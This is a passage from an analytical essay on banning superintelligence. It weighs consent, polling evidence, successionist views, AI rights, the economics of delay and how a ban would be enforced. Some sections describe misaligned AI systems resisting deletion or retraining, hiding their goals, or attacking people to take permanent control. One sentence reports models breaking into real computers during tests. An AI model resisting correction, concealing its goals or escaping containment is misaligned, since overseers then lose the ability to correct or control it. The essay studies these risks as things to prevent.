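F would still be making a decision that is not its to make. In 1905 Minnesota's highest court considered the case of a surgeon who had permission to operate on a patient's right ear. While she was unconscious, he found that her left ear was worse and operated on it instead. The court accepted that the operation was skilful and successful, but held that he had committed assault and battery because she had not agreed to it.

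Politicians have made the same argument about AI. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from March 2026, Sanders objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy. But companies have often reshaped both without a public vote, as they did with the car and the smartphone.

People could still respond to those inventions, though. Cities have closed streets to cars, and schools have banned phones. F's plan would leave no one able to respond. So the argument from authority works against plans that permanently end other people's power to decide, but not against every plan that changes their lives. Häggström goes further and argues that AI companies need democratic consent even if they succeed, because they would upend every part of the labour market, but that reasoning would also have required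 a vote on the steam engine.

F might answer that nobody has to use its system. There is nothing to object to as long as that remains true, because people have kept control. If it stops being true, F and its first customers have decided for everyone else. The argument also gives no reason to stop Company B if it succeeds and people can still overrule its superintelligence through their institutions. But if only B's executives can overrule it, they have taken control for themselves.

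The most serious objection is that asking permission takes time. About 60 million people die each year, and F could save many of them. A surgeon may operate without consent in an emergency, but only because an unconscious patient cannot answer, whereas F can ask people first. If people refused, some would die whom F could have saved, and anyone who judges actions purely by their results will think F should go ahead anyway. But no real company can be certain of success, so the risk of disaster will usually be a further reason to stop it.

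### Whether a government could decide instead

An elected government has authority that a company lacks, such as the power to tax and imprison people. But its authority is mostly over its own citizens, and Americans are only about 4% of humanity. Its authority is also temporary, because voters choose a government for a few years, and in Britain no parliament can bind its successors. A government that permanently removed human control would be using the temporary authority voters gave it to ensure that they could never take it back.

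The argument therefore applies to governments almost as strongly as to companies. It would be hard to reconcile with a ban that exempted the state, as the American ban on private nuclear weapons does. The main difference is that governments can seek a wider mandate, for example through a treaty or a referendum, but a mandate helps only if humanity is entitled to give up control at all.

Browne adds that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. That is true if the technology is uncontrollable, but a government that expected to control it might think the technology served its interests.

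### What people tell pollsters

Opinion polls are some of the best available evidence of what people would agree to, although most recent ones cover only the United States.

Several polls have measured public opinion on the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September in which 64% chose "too quickly" and 8% "too slowly". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives very similar results. Other polls vary more. Digital Today mentions one in which 70% thought AI was advancing too quickly and another in which only 44% did.

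People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and more people chose slowing down than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, came to the same conclusion.

Fewer polls have asked about AI that exceeds human abilities. Two examples are in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

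| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | What should AI companies do? | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
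| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never 64%, as quickly as possible 5% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | Agree 82%, disagree 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
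| AI Policy Institute | Same | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory guardrails? | Ban 21%, guardrails 66% |

The same voters gave the AI Policy Institute three very different levels of support for something like a ban. This is partly because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, so 82% is probably too high. The question that asked voters to choose between a ban and guardrails probably understates support for a ban. Its full wording, in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), describes guardrails that would prevent AI "from evading human control". Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence, so voters were comparing a ban with something that may not be available. The ban in the question was also much broader than a ban on superintelligence, because it covered any system more powerful than existing ones.

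Support for the American bill seems high. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed it in a September Data for Progress poll of over 1,300. But the proposal combined a ban with a pause, so respondents who liked only one of them couldn't say so. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports the narrower finding that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

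These polls do not show that people would support a particular criminal offence after hearing its drawbacks. Many respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence until they read a short description of it from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue. A majority of Americans also cannot give or refuse consent for the rest of the world.

Showing that people have not agreed to the companies' plans takes much less evidence. Only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and only 24% told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. The polls therefore support premise 3 better than they support any specific ban. They also give politicians little mandate, since 39% of adults in Labow's survey trusted neither party to handle AI well.

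## Whether humanity may give up control by choice

A company has no authority to give up control of the future on everyone else's behalf. Humanity as a whole might have that authority, and some people think it should give up control.

### People who welcome a successor

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, believes that AI, or people augmented with AI, will inevitably take over from people as they are now. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single body speaks for humanity or decides how to run the world, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

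If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, a ban would eventually fail, but people can still have good reason to delay something inevitable, just as they wear seat belts even though everyone eventually dies. Sutton needs a different argument to show that succession would be good. He ranks the arrival of designed intelligence with the formation of stars and the origin of life, and in *The future of AI* (2026) he urged people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

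He also suggests that people could see AI systems as their offspring. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. *Why I am not a successionist* also rejects the comparison to offspring. It likens AI succession to a scenario in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

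Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, wants a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he means an entity more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and therefore of greater moral value. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella interviewed the cosmologist Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. The title's condition that the AI systems be conscious is important, because systems that felt nothing could build a magnificent civilisation that nobody enjoyed.

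Greater ability does not obviously bring greater moral value, and neither brings a right to rule. A Nobel laureate, for example, gets one vote like everyone else. *Alignment and succession* argues that it is acceptable to have goals "just because you have them", and that people may keep power even if someone proves that another arrangement would be better.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a more cautious case for handing over control in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that AI systems could become wiser, kinder and much faster at making decisions than people, who have a long record of moral disasters. Under this proposal, people should first have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, are good at philosophy, and have succeeded at less important work, such as running a company. The systems should also remain willing to change their values. That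 would avoid locking in the morality of 2026, but people would still have lost control, because the AI systems would decide what to change.

Bentham's Bulldog compares this to electing representatives, who also make decisions for other people, but voters can dismiss their representatives. Under one proposed compromise, people would keep the solar system and AI systems would manage the rest of the universe. That would leave people in control of their own affairs only if the AI systems could not later take the solar system too.

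### What AI systems might be owed

Sutton also thinks some AI systems may come to have claims of their own. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may sometimes be better to see them as citizens than as tools, and that treating powerful AI as a slave would be unethical.

The law already treats companies as legal persons. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could treat AI systems the same way, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. One of his worries is that a manufacturer could blame an accident on an AI "person" that had no assets to pay damages.

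Public opinion may change before anyone knows whether AI systems have feelings. Pope Leo said in an encyclical in May that these systems feel neither joy nor pain. But The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become conscious* reports that nearly one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 say they have had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot.

If some AI systems can suffer, people should not be cruel to them, and the law should probably protect them, but it does not follow that they should have the final say over people. Bentham's Bulldog would give them political rights, and expects them to make nearly all decisions eventually because there would be so many of them. Equal votes work among people partly because nobody can gain votes by copying themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the only way to keep power from a huge population of digital minds is to disenfranchise them. Another way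 is to create fewer of them, although that does not settle whether those that already exist should have power.

### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib, a lawyer, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that giving AI systems rights would make humans safer, whether or not the systems have feelings. They consider systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from people's. Today such a system would be its owner's property, so the owner could delete or retrain it. The system could foresee this and would have a reason to resist. Each side would also know that a limited attack would invite a counterattack, so if it attacked at all, its best strategy would be to disarm the other permanently.

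Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game between humans and AIs, with invented payoffs.

| What they do | Payoffs without contracts | Payoffs with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, from repeated trade |

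Without contracts, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back is worth 1,000 instead of nothing. If the other side is peaceful, attacking is worth 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace.

A peace treaty between humans and AI systems would not stop either side from attacking, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. In one model, each deal is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 deals both have earned more than they could have gained by attacking. For this to work, AI systems would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

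Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would not be enough on its own. It would burden people and give them little in return, so AI systems would expect people to withdraw it. Trade, by contrast, makes both sides richer, which gives both a reason to continue.

Peace is still not guaranteed, because attacking first remains the best response for each side if it expects the other to attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. The model also assumes that trade will last. If each deal had a one in 1,000 chance of being the last, the two sides could expect about 1,000 deals, worth 3,000, and attacking would look better again.

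Trade might end because AI systems no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a system better than people at everything might hire them, just as a busy lawyer hires an accountant to do a tax return that the lawyer could do faster. This argument holds if the system is short of something people don't need, such as advanced chips. If it is short of energy, which people need to stay alive, it might do better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not protect people from a system powerful enough to win with few losses. They would therefore forbid AI systems from improving themselves without supervision, and would not give them a right to copy themselves freely.

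Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, draws on their work in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argues that an AI system that fears deletion has a reason to hide its goals, whereas one with legal freedoms could pursue them openly. A commenter objected that this is like giving burglars money so they don't have to break in. Whatever the law allows, some AI systems will want something it forbids. Barnett answered that a system with human-level ability that wanted paperclips would do better to buy them than to steal them and risk being switched off. That is probably true, but only while people can still switch it off.

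None of these rights permanently hands over control by itself, because a legislature can change property law, though granting them could lead to a permanent handover. Davidson objects to the theory of gradual disempowerment because income from AI goes to human owners, but that would no longer be true if AI systems owned what they earned. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights could be hard to withdraw, but expect people to unite if AI systems did something frightening. By then, many of those people might work for AI systems or owe them money. Making the rights easier to withdraw, however, would give AI systems less reason to trust people.

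### Who could consent

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults should generally be free to run their own lives, but that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill thought a person's choices should be respected for the sake of his freedom, which this choice would end.

Some philosophers think people may permanently give up their own freedom. Robert Nozick wrote in 1974 that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. People also make choices they cannot reverse, such as donating a kidney, although a donor can still make later decisions. But Nozick's view applies only to people selling themselves, and a vote to give up humanity's control would also give up the control that belongs to children and people not yet born.

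The English Parliament tried to bind future generations in 1689, when it submitted itself and its "heirs and posterities" to the new monarchs for ever. Edmund Burke cited this promise in 1790 as still binding. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the generations before it, and that the dead have no authority over the living.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that later generations enjoy, and that people who leave an old law in place can be taken to accept it. His point about acceptance is a good one, but it works only if people could repeal the law. After an irrevocable handover of control, their silence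 would not be evidence that they accepted it.

### Three votes

If every adult on Earth voted to hand over control permanently, the decision would have more support than any government has ever had, but the vote could not authorise the handover on behalf of everyone else. About two billion children would have had no vote, and another 130 million or so people would be born within a year. Parents make irreversible decisions for their children, such as moving to another country, but they are supposed to let the children take over when they grow up, which a permanent handover would prevent. The vote might show that nobody wronged the voters, but any voter who regretted it the next morning would be in the same position as Mill's slave, who cannot undo his choice to sell himself.

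Suppose that only 60% of the world's adults vote to hand over control permanently. More than two billion adults would then lose control against their will. Majority rule is normally fair to the losers because they can try again. In 1975, 67% of British voters chose to stay in the European Community, and in 2016, 52% chose to leave its successor, the European Union. No later vote could reverse a permanent handover. Requiring 90% support would reduce the number of losers, but they still could not try again.

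Finally, suppose that 60% vote to let AI systems make the final decisions for ten years, after which a majority can take the power back. The other 40% may hate this, but they are much like people who have lost an election, though for a longer term. The vote delegates control without giving it up permanently. Britain gave European institutions some of its law-making powers in 1973 and took them back in 2020, though the process was slow and expensive.

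A right to take power back is of little use if nobody can exercise it. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then every member of parliament supported the Nazis, and they renewed it. AI systems that governed for ten years might similarly influence the vote on whether they should continue. People might also have forgotten how to run hospitals and power grids without them. If the systems could refuse to give up power, the handover would be permanent from the first day, even if its terms allowed people to reverse it.

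People would therefore have to make sure they could still revoke AI's control. They could periodically take back some services and run them without AI, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. If they could not take back a service in a test, that would be a warning not to hand over any more.

### Whether a ban also binds future people

A ban on superintelligence also imposes one generation's choice on the next, as supporters of a handover can point out. But later generations can repeal a ban and decide to build superintelligence, while they cannot undo an irrevocable handover. Even the "permanent" ban that Sanders and Casar propose could be repealed, since it is permanent only in the sense that it has no expiry date.

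This reply is weaker if lawmakers make the ban hard to repeal. A constitutional amendment would let a minority of American states keep the ban even if most voters wanted to repeal it. A treaty would be less of a problem if countries could leave it, as they can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. The worst case would be a ban that AI systems enforced and nobody could end, because that would itself be a permanent loss of control.

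A ban could also allow another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, that superintelligence would have prevented, and the people who died could not then repeal the ban. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that engineered pandemics have about a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, compared with one in ten for AI. On those figures, AI is the larger risk, but the risk of going without it is far from negligible. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that measures to prevent a handover in the near future make it less likely ever to happen, even if it would be a good idea later.

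### An exception for public consent

A law against permanently removing human control should not have an exception for public consent, because no public could consent on behalf of everyone affected. A company should not be able to cite an opinion poll, or even a referendum, as a defense, just as it could not cite a good purpose under the British draft.

A law against permanent loss of control would not forbid revocable delegation, but a law against building superintelligence might. If people later wanted to try such delegation, their legislature could amend the ban. An ordinary vote seems too easy for such a decision, since the British Parliament can pass an emergency law in a day. Sweden's parliament has to approve a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for the ban would give voters time to learn about the proposal and a chance to remove the politicians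 who supported it. It would delay repeal by only a few years, and a majority could still repeal the ban.

Voters would also need good information. Before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, an assembly of 99 citizens heard from experts and made recommendations. A similar assembly could examine evidence about whether people would be able to take power back from AI systems.

No procedure exists for asking everyone in the world whether to give up control. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, so a majority of countries could represent a small minority of people. A treaty could instead require a majority of both countries and population. The European Union has such a rule for many of its laws, which need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Such a requirement would still leave some people subject to a decision they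 opposed, which is acceptable only if they can later help to reverse it.

Any approval should therefore expire unless people renew it. In 1689, the Parliament that claimed to bind posterity for ever also forbade the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The law that governs the armed forces still expires unless Parliament renews it every five years.

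## What a prohibition would cost

Even if a legislature later repealed a ban, people would not recover the benefits they missed while it was in force. A ban might also restrict what researchers can build and publish, and it would give officials new powers over them.

### Lost benefits

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, said that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs, and that many of the worst risks "remain speculative". Castro wanted safety research to continue alongside development and warned that China would not stop.

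People already benefit from existing AI, and a ban on superintelligence alone would leave them free to use it. The benefits of superintelligence are about as speculative as its dangers, because both depend on a system that nobody has built. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure most cancers must also expect it to be extremely capable, and that capability is why other people worry about losing control of it.

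The benefits lost to a ban depend a lot on its scope. A narrow ban on superintelligence would still allow programs that predict the shapes of proteins or find tumours on scans, and medicine could gain a great deal from them. Sanders and Casar's bill would give up more, because it would also pause other advanced AI.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that superintelligence would end all deaths at once if it worked, and kill everyone if it did not. About 63 million of the world's 8.2 billion people died in 2025, according to Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, which is 0.77% of everyone alive. The number of deaths changes little from year to year, with the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) showing 62.4 million in 2024 and a projected 63.6 million in 2026.

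A one-year delay would therefore cause about as many deaths, on average, as a 0.77% chance of killing everyone. If we count only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of disaster by more than about 0.77 percentage points. The exact figure is slightly lower, because people who die during the delay cannot also die in the disaster. If the chance of disaster after the delay is p, the delay has to cut the chance by more than 0.77 × (1 − p) points, which is about 0.6 points when p is 20%.

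To justify waiting a year, Company B would have to cut its risk from 5% to about 4.3% in that time. A company that started at 20% would only have to reach 19.4%. But a company that started at 0.5% could not justify the delay even if it removed all of the risk.

A longer delay has to remove more risk to be justified. About 8% of the people now alive will die within ten years, so by this reasoning nobody should wait ten years to remove a 5% risk. A permanent ban does worst, because everyone now alive would eventually die of something else.

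These results depend on several assumptions, and some of them matter much more than others.

| Changed assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 points |
| Superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| It would cure diseases but not slow ageing, so each person it saved would gain 10 years, while each person it killed would lose 40 | 0.19 points |
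| Something else has a 0.03% chance of killing everyone during the delay | 0.80 points |
| Only humanity's survival matters, and the same 0.03% chance applies | 0.03 points |

The 0.03% is Ord's one in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics, spread evenly over a hundred years. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but exposes people to such dangers for longer, so whether the delay helps depends on which risk is larger.

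How quickly the cures reach people matters less, because even if they took ten years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would still push the whole process back by a year.

The calculation also counts only deaths. If a superintelligence took control permanently and kept everyone alive, the launch would count as a complete success. Someone who thinks people would lose something important if they lost control should accept a delay for a smaller cut in the risk of death than the calculation requires, provided the delay also made a takeover less likely.

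### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers income as well as lives. In the model, people run a powerful AI for as many years as they choose. Each year makes them richer by a proportion g, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. They should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where c is a person's yearly consumption and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption by g from then on, but there is a chance δ that they lose the rest of their lives. The gain and the loss balance when δ × v(c) equals g.

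Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, which is about 6 times annual consumption per person, about $40,000. Suppose an AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. In his model, people should use the AI as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times annual consumption, because 10 is the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. They should switch the AI off when it reaches 10 times consumption.

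How soon that happens depends on γ, the number economists use for how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so they should never start.

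In a second version of the model, people run the whole risk at once, when they first switch the AI on. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, so Company B's 5% would be slightly too high. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much people can enjoy it. But if the AI also halved the death rate, they should accept a risk of up to 29%, because extra years of life, unlike extra money, are worth about as much as the years people put at risk.

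ITIF's argument from medical benefits is therefore much stronger than its argument from productivity and lower prices. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, since they gain more from each extra dollar, so a ban that suits rich people might not suit poor people.

Jones invented the yearly risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the model, and acknowledges that it leaves out safety research and the choice to wait. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider the chance of extinction worse, because extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild.

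### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today could lose a lot from a long delay. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%, since even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

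That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, it may be better to wait, and Bostrom calculates the best delay as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate now and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is less than 1, people should launch at once. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations, including these:

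| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Each year the risk falls by a share of what remains, so a 20% risk that falls by 10% is 18% a year later. Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch, because waiting barely reduces the risk when progress is slow, and the risk soon becomes small when progress is fast.

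The death rate in the formula is too high for short delays. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is 0.77%, because most people now alive will not die for decades. With that rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years, or perhaps ten allowing for ageing during the wait. In the model, launching at once is still best when the risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year.

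Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once a system exists and researchers can test it. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AI is nearly ready to launch, then pausing for months or a few years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on building superintelligence would rule this out, since researchers would have nothing to test. But the plan works only if the system stays contained during testing, and several companies' models broke into real computers during tests in 2026. The developer also needs a large enough lead to pause without being overtaken, and Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

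All of this counts only people who are already alive. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that if future people count equally, safety matters far more than speed. The universe could support life for billions of years, so even a delay of millions of years would lose only a small part of what is possible, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't retract this. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, although it may be part of a more plausible one.

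In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström regards Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. One weakness of the comparison with surgery is that patients can refuse an operation, while a company that launches superintelligence makes the same choice for everyone. An 80-year-old with cancer might reasonably take a 20% risk that a healthy parent of small children would not, and Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry.

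The paper also puts no value on control. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. That conclusion may follow if only the length and quality of people's lives matter, but it leaves out the loss of control that a ban is meant to prevent.

Sterri and Skjelbred support a lasting ban on advanced AI in *Automation and Its Discontents*, but they worry that it could stall or stigmatise research on making AI safe. They also warn that if a ban covered only the use of AI, developers could keep improving it in private and then release it all at once when the ban ended. A ban should therefore cover development as well as use, and expressly permit safety research on weaker systems.

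### Whether training a model is speech

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts have applied it to some computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program he wrote as a graduate student, and a federal court held that the program's source code was speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, because people read and discuss them. The two think it probably doesn't protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because the weights instruct a machine and people can't read them.

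The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that language models are a form of expression. Developers choose the writing they train a model on, so a model trained only on Fox News would produce text with a different outlook from one trained on MSNBC. A model is a string of numbers that nobody can read without a computer, but so is a digital photograph, which is still expression. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, similarly compares choosing training data and goals to making editorial decisions.

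Courts have barely begun to answer the question. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech was "not prepared" to say it was, and the case then settled. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The judge left the law in force for now but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to LawAI.

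A ban could be constitutional even if training is speech. American courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, mainly to laws that target what people express. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Courts are more lenient when a law targets conduct and restricts speech only as a side effect. That test seems more appropriate for a ban on superintelligence, which targets what a system can do, regardless of the views it expresses. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to any law that limited the size or development of language models, but accepts that some laws pass it. Preventing a permanent loss of human control is surely a compelling interest. The government would find it harder to prove that the danger was real and that requiring a licence would not be enough.

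A ban on publishing research would be much harder to justify. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after others published similar information. Few papers on AI would come as close to describing a weapon. A ban that punished people for building a system but left them free to write about it would be easier to defend and would harm science less.

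European law protects the same freedoms but lets governments restrict them more easily. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, allows limits on expression that are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security and public safety. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" but prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. European courts would probably ask whether a milder rule could achieve the same aim, so a ban that lifts once a developer has proved its system safe would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

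### The power to enforce a ban

To enforce a ban, officials need to know who is training which AI systems. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, a new federal agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Inspectors with access to every large data centre could learn companies' secrets or harass the president's critics. Bostrom warns that the machinery needed to enforce a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction.

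The American government can already stop companies from offering AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government imposed export controls on them, according to Mike Masnick (2026) of the blog Techdirt. But courts can limit such powers. In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in a separate dispute with the Department of War. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, sees the case as a warning about officials who make flimsy national security claims against businesses. Because judges usually defer to the government on national security, a statute should require officials to show the court evidence.

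Inspectors also would not need to enter people's homes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private factories, and the American law that implements it generally requires a warrant if the owner refuses. A law on AI could give inspectors similar access to the largest data centres without covering personal computers. Such inspections would stop working if better methods let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Bostrom mentions that possibility as a reason not to pause for too long.

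A ban that applied only to companies could leave superintelligence to the state. The state's leaders could then use obedient AI to permanently take control from everyone else, much as Company E's executives hope to do. Bostrom expects an exemption for national security to move AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup.

Letting companies build superintelligence would not remove this danger, because a government could take over any company that succeeded. The objection is therefore a reason to extend the ban to governments, not to abandon it. The American bill says that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence. Courts normally presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, so lawmakers who want the ban to cover the Pentagon should name it in the bill.

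Governments sometimes give up powerful weapons. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, under international inspection. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. That treaty had no inspectors, so a promise not to build superintelligence would need inspections that included military sites. Prosecutors who answer to the president are unlikely to charge a laboratory the president controls. A secret project would be harder to hide if independent inspectors reported to the legislature and the law protected staff who exposed it.

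Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company stops only for as long as its lead lasts, because that needs no inspectors and ends when a rival catches up. It would end then even if no one had solved the safety problem. An international ban with no military exemption would do more to prevent a coup, but Bostrom fears it could become permanent, since there would be nowhere left to develop the technology.

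Officials could abuse the power to enforce a ban. But as long as the inspectorate depends on human staff, those staff can refuse to cooperate, and a later government can abolish the inspectorate. By contrast, a government with an obedient superintelligence might never have to leave office.

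## How much risk should trigger the rule, and who must prove it

Company B puts the chance that its plan fails at 5%. A legislature has to decide whether 5% is too high. It also has to decide what happens if the company revises its estimate to 0.1% while its critics say 50%, and nobody can show who is right.

### Weighing the risk against the benefit

The simplest rule forbids a plan when its expected harm is greater than its benefit. Let p be the chance of disaster, L the size of the loss, and B the benefit (not the company). The rule forbids the plan when p × L is greater than B, so the highest acceptable risk is

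p* = B/L

People must agree on L to use this formula, but they disagree about L for a permanent loss of human control. Suppose a plan would bring the world $20 trillion.

| What people count as the loss | Size of the loss | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of the world's output | $1,000 trillion | 1 in 50 |
| The lives of everyone now alive, at $10 million each | $82,000 trillion | 1 in 4,100 |
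| The same, plus everyone born in the next million years | $1.3 billion trillion | 1 in 65 million |
| Nothing, because people would live comfortably under AI | 0 | Any risk |

The $10 million is slightly less than the figure American regulators use to decide how much to spend on preventing a death, and a million years is roughly how long a mammal species lasts. The benefit, B, is also open to dispute. If people born in the distant future would share in it, B grows and the third threshold rises again. Jones's model offers one way to set L, by valuing extinction at no more than the sum of the individual deaths.

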